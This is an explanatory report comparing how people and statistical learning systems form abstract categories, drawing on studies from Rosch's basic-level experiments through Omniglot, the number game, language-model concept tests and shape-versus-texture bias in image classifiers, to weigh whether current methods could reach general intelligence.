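# Human Abstraction and Machine Learning: Can Statistical Methods Reach General Intelligence Within Decades?

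## The question and the terms it uses

People can learn a new category from very few examples. A child who has seen one pangolin, a scaly mammal that eats ants, can usually recognise another in a drawing, even though the drawing has no depth and perhaps no colour. An image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, has traditionally needed many labelled photographs to do the same. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) describes Ecoset, a research collection of about 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, or about 2,700 per category.

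Image classifiers are built by statistical (or probabilistic) learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a program until it assigns high probability to the data it has seen and to similar data. The language models behind today's chatbots are built the same way on a far larger scale. Researchers disagree about whether this method can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do or learn the full range of mental tasks people can, and whether it could do so within decades. Much of the disagreement is about abstraction, which means representing what the members of a category share while leaving out their other details.

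Experiments on children support the pangolin example, with limits. *Dialogic Book-Sharing as a Privileged Intersubjective Space* recounts Preissler and Carey's finding that, by 18 to 24 months, children who hear a new word paired with a line drawing of an unfamiliar object apply the word to the real object rather than the drawing. But *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* (Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea, 2018) reports that infants transfer names most easily from photographs and least easily from cartoons. Strouse and her colleagues also warn that a child who learns about camouflage from a picture of a green frog may tie the idea to greenness and fail to apply it to other animals. So young children also rely on surface resemblance. They differ more clearly from the classifier in sample efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level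 of performance.

One pangolin is also an example of a mammal, a scaly thing and a brown thing. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these generalisations to others that fit the evidence equally well. Bayesian models of concept learning represent this bias as the probabilities the learner starts with. Part of people's bias is an expectation about how broad a category a word will name.

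### Categories and their levels

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a category as a number of objects that people treat as equivalent. One category can include another, as animals include dogs and dogs include poodles. The more a category includes, the more abstract it is, because calling a poodle an animal leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes it from a trout. Psychologists call "animal" a superordinate category, "dog" a basic-level category and "poodle" a subordinate category. People use the basic level by default.

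Rosch and her colleagues tested whether the basic level was more than a habit of speech. They gave 200 students the names of objects at different levels and asked them to list each object's attributes. Seven judges then corrected the lists. "Furniture" had no common attributes, while tables, lamps and chairs averaged 7.0, and narrower categories such as kitchen chairs averaged 7.8. Nearly all the common attributes are therefore gained in going from furniture to chair, rather than from chair to kitchen chair.

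Other experiments in the series had similar results. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a match when the name was basic-level, 591 when it was superordinate, and 659 when it was subordinate. Three-year-olds were asked which two of three pictures were the same kind of thing, a task where guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 99% of the time when the pair came from one basic category (two cats, say) and 55% of the time when it was something like a car and a train.

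The basic level for the researchers' students was tree, fish and bird, rather than maple, trout and sparrow as the researchers had expected. Knowledge seems to change which level is basic. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, used subordinate names as often as basic ones and categorised just as fast with them.

Rosch's group explained the basic level through cue validity. The cue validity of a feature x for a category y is the conditional probability P(y | x), for instance the probability that a thing with feathers is a bird. Adding up the cue validities of a category's attributes gives a score for the whole category. Furniture scores low because its members have few attributes in common, and kitchen chairs score low because other chairs have most of the same attributes. "Chair" does best. (The score is not itself a probability, and it can exceed 1. If it were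 one, the broadest category would always win, as a footnote in the paper concedes.)

This explanation is statistical. Feathers and wings occur together in the world, and on Rosch's account the categories people use most follow such correlations. A machine that only tracks correlations might therefore find many of the same categories.

### How people represent a category

The oldest account is that people know a definition for each category, a rule that every member satisfies and nothing else does. That works for triangles and even numbers but, as Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out, it works badly for games, because no such rule covers them all.

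Prototype theories replace the rule with a summary of what members are typically like. People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and Rosch and Mervis proposed that the more attributes a member shares with other members, the more typical it seems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorisation describes the classic experiment, by Posner and Keele in 1968. They drew a pattern of dots, made distorted copies by shifting each dot at random, and taught people to classify the copies. People then classified the original, which they had never seen, better than new distortions and almost as well as the copies they had studied. Posner and Keele concluded that people had abstracted the central pattern.

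Medin and Schaffer (1978) showed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that this conclusion does not follow. In their exemplar theory, people store individual examples and no summary. A new item brings to mind the stored examples it resembles, and the probability of putting it in a category is its total similarity to that category's examples divided by its total similarity to all stored examples. Each feature that differs multiplies the similarity between two items by some number s between 0 and 1. If s = 0.5, an animal that differs from one stored pangolin in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An animal that differs from both in two features has a total of only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a close match and a distant one together count for more than two middling ones. Under this rule, people can classify a prototype they have never seen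 well because it resembles many stored examples. Across four experiments, the exemplar theory fitted people's answers better than the prototype theories did.

In Keil's skunk example, children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports in its entry on concepts. Prototype and example accounts don't easily explain this, because the animal is now closer to cats in every visible feature. Theory accounts hold that people categorise with causal knowledge about what an animal is made of, where it came from and what its parts are for. Most psychologists now accept that people use prototypes, examples and theories on different occasions, even for the same category.

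The distinction also applies to machines. *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes prototypes as the product of a simple statistical process of association. The theory account arose partly in reaction to that picture of the mind. Hardly anyone doubts that a computer can average or store examples, but there is doubt about whether statistics can get a learner to the kind of judgment made in the skunk example.

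### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. In an image classifier the pixel values go in, and out comes a probability for each possible label, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for a single picture is

loss = −log p(correct answer).

Suppose the picture is of a pangolin. If the network gives "pangolin" a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. If it gives 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. For each weight w, the training algorithm works out how the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

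new w = old w − η × (∂loss/∂w),

where η sets the size of the step. Then it does the same with more pictures, often millions of times over.

The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. If nine in ten blurry brown shapes of a certain sort are pangolins and the tenth is a pine cone, a network that always assigns 0.9 to pangolin and 0.1 to pine cone has an average loss of about 0.33. One that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.47, because its loss is so high on the rare pine cone.

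Nothing in the procedure specifies scales, ancestry or reasons. If every pangolin in the training set stood in a forest, weights that respond to leaves would reduce the loss just as well as weights that respond to pangolins. We can distinguish the two only by testing generalisation, which is correct performance on cases outside the training data.

A language model is trained with the same loss on text. After "the pangolin curled into a", the next word in the original document might be "ball", and the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to "ball". (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) The correct next word is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on a large part of what people have written.

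Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, which are scored by human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. The algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This changes the target from what a writer put next to what succeeds, and a model can in principle arrive at answers that appear nowhere in its training text. Reinforcement learning still adjusts probabilities in small steps, but "fitting probabilities to data" describes the first stage much better than the second, so anyone arguing about the limits of statistical learning needs to specify which stage they mean.

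### The two arguments

The sceptical argument runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence requires abstract categories that apply to cases unlike the examples.
2. Fitting probabilities to data yields surface regularities, meaning features that happen to occur together in the data, and does not yield abstract categories.
3. More data and bigger networks only add more surface regularities.
4. So AGI will require new methods.

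The argument on the other side starts from prediction.

1. Sufficiently varied data contain too many different cases for surface regularities to predict them all well, so good prediction requires abstraction.
2. More data, computing power and training keep improving prediction.
3. General intelligence needs no form of abstraction that this process cannot reach.
4. So more data, computing power and training will produce AGI.

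The two sides disagree most directly about what a network contains once it predicts successfully, which is partly an empirical question. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) reports a closely related test. People treat "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" differently. Wings are part of what it is to be an airplane, whereas passengers are merely common. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the truth of the first sentence at 2.9 and the second at 1.8. When the sentences added "because they are airplanes", the ratings fell to 2.6 and 0.6. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues had argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, since the sentences have the same form, and Prasada later suggested that an associative system might be unable even to represent it.

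Hu and colleagues collected 208 such statements and tested whether language models separated the two sorts once the analysis controlled for how common each property is. Six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, largely failed because they tracked little besides how common a property was. GPT-3.5 barely separated the two sorts, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did so clearly. GPT-4's item-by-item ratings correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the BERT-type models.

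This is strong evidence against the claim that text statistics can never yield the distinction, though the sequence of models makes it look cleaner than it is. The researchers tested the older models by measuring the similarity between internal representations of words, but tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking them questions, so only the step between those two is a direct comparison. Those two had also been trained further to answer questions, and their training data are unknown. Still, in 2020 the older models' failure would have looked like good evidence for the sceptics, and that failure did not persist in later models.

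Both arguments rest on an assumption that no single experiment will settle. The sceptic assumes that general intelligence needs abstract categories, though a system might perform as well without them. The optimist assumes that statistical methods can learn every form of abstraction that general intelligence needs, but success with airplanes and wings does not show that they can, for example, invent a new concept in mathematics.

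### Three separate questions

People on both sides often confuse three questions: whether machines form categories as people do, whether machines can match what people do with their categories, and when they will do so.

The evidence on the first is mixed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models reproduce people's typicality judgements and generalise more readily from robins to birds than from penguins to birds. Sawyer and colleagues asked two small models that handle images and text to describe pictures in minimal words. The models used the basic-level name 60% and 52% of the time, and slightly less when told to answer as experts. Human experts also use basic-level names less often. Rosch's students used them about 99% of the time. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because the scoring looked for the dataset's own label and would have counted a synonym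 as a miss.

Other comparisons show larger differences. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a member of a category. Across 14 categories with full human data, the models' most common answer made up 75% of their responses, compared with 34% for people's most common answer. The two groups shared a top answer in only 5 categories. The human answers came from an older study with a somewhat different procedure. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that models and people connect with abstract concepts. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. The best model's pattern correlated with people's at about 0.38, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 0.97 for human agreement.

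None of this shows whether machines can match people's performance. Medin and Schaffer's work showed that a learner with a prototype and a learner with only stored examples can classify the same unseen pattern correctly. A machine could likewise have peculiar categories and give the right answers, or have very human typicality ratings and be unable to do much with them. Machines that categorise differently from people should still be tested on unusual cases, where the difference is most likely to affect their answers.

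A forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will come, which people in the field call a timeline, requires more than a view about abstraction. Even if the sceptics are right that AGI needs new methods, somebody may invent them next year. The necessary data or computing power may also take longer to become available than the optimists expect, even if they are right that current methods suffice.

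Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on whether a system must match a typical adult or the best experts, and on whether it must do physical work as well as desk work. Forecast dates depend on the definition. This report's working definition is AI that can do or learn the full range of mental tasks people can, whether or not it thinks as they do. The loosest word in it is "learn", because the definition sets no limit on how many examples the system may need. Readers would disagree about whether a system qualifies if it can master any trade but needs a thousand times as many examples as an apprentice.

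## Learning a concept from a few examples: numbers and handwritten characters

In the late 1990s the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised the number game to study how people generalise from very few examples. A computer program holds a hidden concept, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". The player sees one or more numbers that fit the concept, then judges how likely other numbers up to 100 are to fit it.

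In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum gave the game to eight people. After seeing only the number 16, they rated most other numbers fairly similarly, but gave slightly higher ratings to numbers that resembled 16. They rated 8 higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, and the ratings dropped below 0.5 about two or three numbers beyond the smallest and largest examples.

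Many psychologists attributed results like these to two separate mental processes, one that applies rules and one that judges similarity. Tenenbaum's model produces both patterns from one formula. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which is a set of numbers, and gives each hypothesis h a prior, P(h), which is its probability before the learner sees any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the examples X. For a hypothesis that contains all n examples,

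P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ,

where |h| is the number of members in the set. A hypothesis that leaves out any of the examples gets a probability of zero. The factor 1/|h| comes from an assumption that the program picks its examples at random from the concept, so that each member has a 1/|h| chance of appearing each time. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for small sets the size principle.

Suppose "powers of two" (the six numbers from 2 to 64) and "even numbers" (fifty numbers) have equal priors. After one example, 16, the odds in favour of powers of two are (1/6) ÷ (1/50), or about 8 to 1. After four examples, 16, 8, 2 and 64, the odds are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Both hypotheses fit all four examples, but four even numbers chosen at random would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

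To rate a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. When the only example is 16, the probability is spread over many hypotheses, such as even numbers, square numbers and short runs of numbers around 16, so the ratings vary gradually. After four powers of two, nearly all the probability is on one hypothesis and the ratings are close to 0 or 1. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. It accounted for 74% without the size principle, and 47% when it used only the smallest set that fitted the examples instead of averaging over hypotheses.

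### The hypotheses that the designer leaves out

The size principle can favour contrived hypotheses over natural ones. "Powers of two except 32" contains all four examples and has only five members, so the examples are (6/5)⁴, or about 2, times as likely under it as under "powers of two". "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four examples, which makes them (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely as under "powers of two". If the only candidates were these three hypotheses and "powers of two except 4", all with equal priors, the model would give 32 about a 30% chance of belonging to the concept, whereas people treat it as nearly certain to belong.

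Since the examples don't make the strange hypotheses improbable, a Bayesian model has to do it through the prior. Tenenbaum gave them a prior of zero by leaving them off his list of hypotheses. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, he listed 5,083. These were 5,050 runs of consecutive numbers and 33 sets defined by a mathematical property, such as being odd, being prime, or ending in a particular digit. He gave those 33 half of the total prior probability, so an average property started out about 150 times as probable as an average run.

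Tenenbaum had some evidence for these choices. Earlier researchers had analysed how similar people find the digits 0 to 9, and found the same two kinds of set. But this means that the model starts with concepts people already have, and much of the abstraction is already in the list and the priors. Its formula explains how someone who knows about even numbers and powers of two would choose between them after four examples, but not how anyone came to have the concept of a power.

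The model's priors also only roughly match those of real people. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested Tenenbaum's model on a larger collection of human answers and found a correlation of 0.66 between its predictions and those answers. For example, given the numbers 66 and 78, the model assigns "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but most people either miss that rule or find it unconvincing.

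### Drawing an unfamiliar character

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied the Bayesian approach to handwritten characters, which are messier than numbers. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images. In their main test, a person or a machine sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 different characters from the same alphabet, so random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

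Their model, Bayesian program learning, is a kind of program induction, which means learning by searching for a short program that would produce the examples. Here the program is a procedure for drawing the character. The model can invent a new character in four steps:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many smaller movements make up each stroke.
2. It picks those movements from a library, with the probability of each one depending on the movement before it.
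3. It sets the size and exact curve of each movement.
4. It chooses where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at the end of one, somewhere along one, or independently.

To draw one example of the character, the model adds some tremor to the strokes, shifts and stretches the whole, and simulates ink on a grid of pixels. Every choice has a probability, so the probabilities multiply:

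P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing).

The model learned these probabilities and the library of movements from a background set of 964 characters in 30 alphabets, none of which appeared in the test.

To recognize a character, the model works backward from a single image, searching for the drawing procedures most likely to have produced it and keeping the best few. It then refits each procedure to the 20 candidates and chooses the candidate with the highest probability given the first image. Two people's versions of a character may overlap poorly as images even when they were drawn with the same strokes. A simple method that compared the images directly had an error rate of 38.8%.

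People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for Bayesian program learning and 8.0%, 13.5% and 34.8% for three neural networks. Lake and his colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when it could use only a single stroke for each character, and to 11.0% when it could not use what the background set had taught it about how drawings of the same character vary.

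People can also draw a new character and invent others like it, so the researchers tested the model on these tasks with what they called visual Turing tests. A judge saw nine new drawings of a character by people and nine by the model, and had to say which set came from the machine. Judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When they could watch the characters being drawn, they were right 59% of the time. When people and the model each made up new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time.

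These results are good evidence that a probabilistic learner can get a usable concept from one example, but weaker evidence against neural networks, because the comparison was uneven. Bayesian program learning trained on recorded pen movements, whereas the networks had only the images. The designers of Bayesian program learning also built in the fact that characters consist of pen strokes, which the people who took the test knew too. Even with this help, the model lacked knowledge of some features that people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines, and the optional bar across a 7.

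### What happened to the Omniglot test

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the first three years of attempts by other researchers. Many of the new neural networks relied on meta-learning, in which a network trains on thousands of small classification tasks instead of one large one, until it becomes good at that type of problem. Each task has a few characters, with one example of each.

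Most researchers reported impressive results on an easier version of the test. They mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one. They also used more background alphabets and quadrupled the number of background characters by counting each quarter-turn rotation as a new character. The prototypical network, a well-known design, had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions, but 13.7% when Lake and his colleagues retrained it for the original test.

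The table gives error rates (%) for choosing among characters from the same alphabet, with different amounts of background training. People's error rate was 4.5%, which the researchers regard as an upper limit because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

| System | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3 | 4.2 | – |
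| Simple convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.1 | 6.0 |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3 | – | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0 |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5 |

The last two systems also trained on stretched and distorted copies of the images. With these extra images, the attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by repeatedly looking at parts of each, made fewer errors than people. So by 2018 a network could match people at recognising a character from one example, but it needed far more training. When the background set shrank from 30 alphabets to 5, the error rate of Bayesian program learning barely rose, while the prototypical network's more than doubled.

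Lake and his colleagues think five alphabets is closer to human experience, since most people know only one or a few. This seems right about alphabets, but people have also spent years looking at and drawing other shapes, so five alphabets probably understates their preparation. The researchers' other complaint is harder to answer. As of 2019, nobody else had tried to do all five of their tasks, which included drawing new examples and inventing new characters, with one model.

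Neural networks soon became almost perfect at the easier test, classifying Omniglot characters, which is partly why Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built a harder replacement, *OmniPrint*. An argument against neural networks based on few-example learning therefore has to rest on how much background training they need, or on what else they can do with a concept besides classify examples of it.

### Bottom-up and top-down learning

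The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2017), in *Making AI More Human*, describes the two approaches as bottom-up and top-down. A bottom-up learner extracts patterns from raw data. For example, a bottom-up spam filter compares millions of labelled messages and finds the combinations of features that separate spam from the rest. A top-down learner starts with hypotheses about what produces the data and checks which predicts the data best.

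Gopnik illustrates top-down reasoning with an email she received from a strangely named journal, inviting her to write an article. It had none of the usual signs of spam. But she knew that spammers exploit greed, that academics are greedy for publications, and that some legitimate journals charge their authors. She also noticed that the journal's title had nothing to do with her work. From this one message, she worked out that somebody might be running a fake journal to collect fees. Her main example of a machine that learns top-down is Bayesian program learning.

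Bottom-up learning needs a great deal of data, and top-down learning needs someone to work out the right hypotheses in advance. Gopnik argues that young children somehow avoid both requirements. They can learn from one or two examples, and they also extract concepts that were not there to begin with. She says we have almost no idea how the more creative part of this works.

Both approaches are probabilistic, which matters for the dispute about AGI. Bayesian program learning fits its library of pen movements to data and selects a drawing procedure that makes the image probable. Tenenbaum's model works entirely by calculating probabilities. The leading models of human abstraction are therefore statistical, and the sceptic's premise that fitting probabilities to data yields only surface regularities is not always true.

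A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that a neural network will not acquire the right hypotheses and priors unless a designer supplies them. This is much more plausible, and it was a fair reading of the evidence in 2015. The disagreement is then about which probabilistic methods suffice and where priors come from.

The two approaches may also be compatible. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks complement each other because they describe the mind at different levels. On this view, a Bayesian model specifies what a good learner should conclude from the evidence, and a network could be the mechanism that reaches that conclusion. If so, it should be possible to put a Bayesian prior into a network.

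### Training a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to do this with formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule. One of the simplest consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. McCoy and Griffiths started from a Bayesian learner developed by Yang and Piantadosi. Its prior favours languages with short definitions, and it can learn many patterns from ten or fewer strings.

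The researchers trained the network by meta-learning. In each round, they drew a language at random from the Bayesian prior, trained a copy of the network on some strings from it, and tested the copy on other strings from the same language. Then they adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. After many thousands of rounds, the network could quickly learn a new language of this sort from its starting weights.

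McCoy and Griffiths tested the prepared network on 56 languages that were not used in its training. It came close to the Bayesian learner's score, whereas an identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach the same score. The prepared network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. That speed let the researchers train the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, which would have been impractical with the Bayesian learner. The prepared network learned some features of English better than an ordinary network did, including how phrases nest inside one another.

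In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) reply that the network received a good starting point, not a prior. Their clearest evidence comes from a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They trained the network on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 of each letter. It could tell where a string should end for up to 38 of each letter, but was wrong at every greater length they tested. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner finds the rule and is right at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this because their score covered only the 25 most frequent strings, which are mostly short. Well and colleagues also found that the network got worse on new strings if it trained on a language for too long.

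This criticism seems right about the rule. The network did generalise from 16 to 38, but it had learned to count approximately, not that the two numbers must be equal. People would also lose count of 45 As in a row, but they could state the rule. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer an explanation that fits. They found that preparing a network on a single well-chosen language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, and concluded that the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for short definitions.

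Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) had already used a similar method for concepts in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, and Lake and colleagues took it further in their 2026 study of the number game. They first trained a network to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, which it did almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997), and then trained it on people's answers to 178 sets of example numbers. On sets it had not seen, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers. Tenenbaum's priors were evidently a very useful starting point, even though people's expectations differ from them.

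This work shows that a network can learn at least some of the biases that a Bayesian designer would write down. It provides less evidence about where else such biases could come from, because in each case a person designed the model that generated the training examples.

### Language models and few-example rules

Language models are a better test of that question because nobody gives them a list of hypotheses about numbers. If they have suitable priors, they learned them in training, mostly from text.

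The earlier results were poor. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. After one example, o1-mini accepted almost nothing except that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a mathematical property with it. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. Of the Bayesian variants the researchers tried, the one that best described o1-mini ignores priors and picks the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable. By the size principle, that is the smallest set that fits, which for one example is the number alone. The answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model had even less structure.

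Those models are now old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026, using 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, some of them about concept learning. Larger and newer models gave answers closer to people's, but this similarity increased considerably more slowly than the same models' scores on mathematics and coding tests.

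Across all the text experiments in CogGym, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the researchers estimate that a second group of people would account for 93%. This gap is large, but it measures resemblance to people, not accuracy, and most of the experiments ask for judgements that have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. On the eleven experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Eleven experiments are too few to establish that the two are equally accurate, and Gemini tended to do worse relative to people on the experiments where its answers resembled theirs least.

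Language models can also supply hypotheses for another program to test. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) examines a method in which a language model proposes rules in ordinary words, translates them into programs, runs the programs on the examples, and revises the rules that fail. This method worked better than asking the model to write a program directly, and it learned rules about as well as people did. It still had faults at several stages, including proposing and revising rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that people, like reasoning models, often settle on rules that are too simple or that fit only some of the examples when they solve the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

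In this method the language model supplies the hypotheses, whereas Tenenbaum drew up his 5,083 by hand. This is a serious problem for the narrower sceptical claim, because the useful hypotheses came from training on data rather than from a designer's list. A sceptic can object that the text came from people who already had the concepts, but most people also learn what a power of two is from somebody else, so the objection applies only to concepts that nobody has formed yet.

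## Recognising objects in photographs: surface features, shapes and levels of category

ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main test of image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and later networks quickly improved on it. One of them, ResNet-50, had the right category among its top five guesses for about 93% of photographs it had not been trained on. Both are convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns and combine them over many layers. A common explanation of their success was that they combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into the shape of a whole car.

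That would be a form of abstraction, since a shape leaves out colour, material and background. But the ImageNet score could not confirm it, because a network could also score well by using other clues that go with the label. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes networks that Brendel and Bethge had designed to look only at small square patches, with no way of relating distant parts of the image. A network using patches 33 pixels wide scored 86% on the same five-guess measure, and one using patches 9 pixels wide, too small to contain the outline of almost any object, still scored 70%. So success on ImageNet showed that statistical learning could separate 1,000 categories of photograph, but not that it needed shapes to do so.

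### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and his colleagues tested whether people and neural networks rely more on shape or texture to recognise objects. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images.

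The researchers counted only the answers that matched one of the two categories in the image:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network answers "cat" for 20 of 100 such images, "elephant" for 60 and something else for the other 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

This looks like what the sceptic predicts, because the networks learned that elephant skin and the label "elephant" occur together in the data. But the researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. When the researchers trained and tested the network limited to 9-pixel patches on the repainted images, its accuracy fell from 70% to 10%, which confirms that small patches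 were no longer enough.

The new ResNet-50 also generalised better. It scored 83% on ordinary photographs without training on any, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16% on repainted ones. It coped better with most kinds of distortion too, though not with blur. Both networks had the same design, so the preference for texture must have come from the data. However, people had to identify the misleading clue and remove it, which the network would not have done by itself.

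### How much of the gap closed

Larger classifiers narrowed the gap. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported the closest match yet to people on shape and texture. Image generators soon did better, although they were smaller and had trained on less data. A generator learns to produce pictures from descriptions, and researchers can use it as a classifier by checking which description best accounts for a picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for the generator Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with 96% for people. This suggests that a network's training task matters more here than its size.

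Changing the order of a network's visual experience can also increase its shape bias. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the way human eyesight develops. They began training with blurred, low-contrast, poorly coloured pictures and gradually improved them on a schedule taken from studies of people from birth to age 25. On the Ecoset photographs, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%, about the level of a four-year-old. A milder version reached 70% and recognised ordinary photographs slightly better than the standard network. Most of the effect came from contrast. The contrast schedule alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for the blur schedule alone.

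*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that image classifiers shifted markedly from relying on texture towards relying on shape when they were trained with language guidance.

### What the texture test measured

Several researchers have since argued that the conflicting images are a poor measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so texture took up more of the picture. The people in the original experiment also chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

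Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of their accuracy people and models kept. An old-style ResNet-50 kept 80% when texture was smoothed away. It kept 83% when the picture was cut into a 3 × 3 grid and the pieces were shuffled, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up small parts such as eyes and handles. With the 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%, and a newer convolutional network kept 65%.

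The researchers conclude that the old networks relied on local shape rather than texture. The 80% figure probably understates the role of texture, because the smoothing left roughly half of the fine detail in place by their measure. They also mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. But the argument about abstraction depends little on whether the old networks used texture, such as an elephant's skin, or local shape, such as its toenails. Either way, they relied on small local details much more than people did, and better training removed most of the difference.

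A high shape bias is also weaker evidence of human-like vision than it appears. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture raised networks' scores, even though this added no information about shape.

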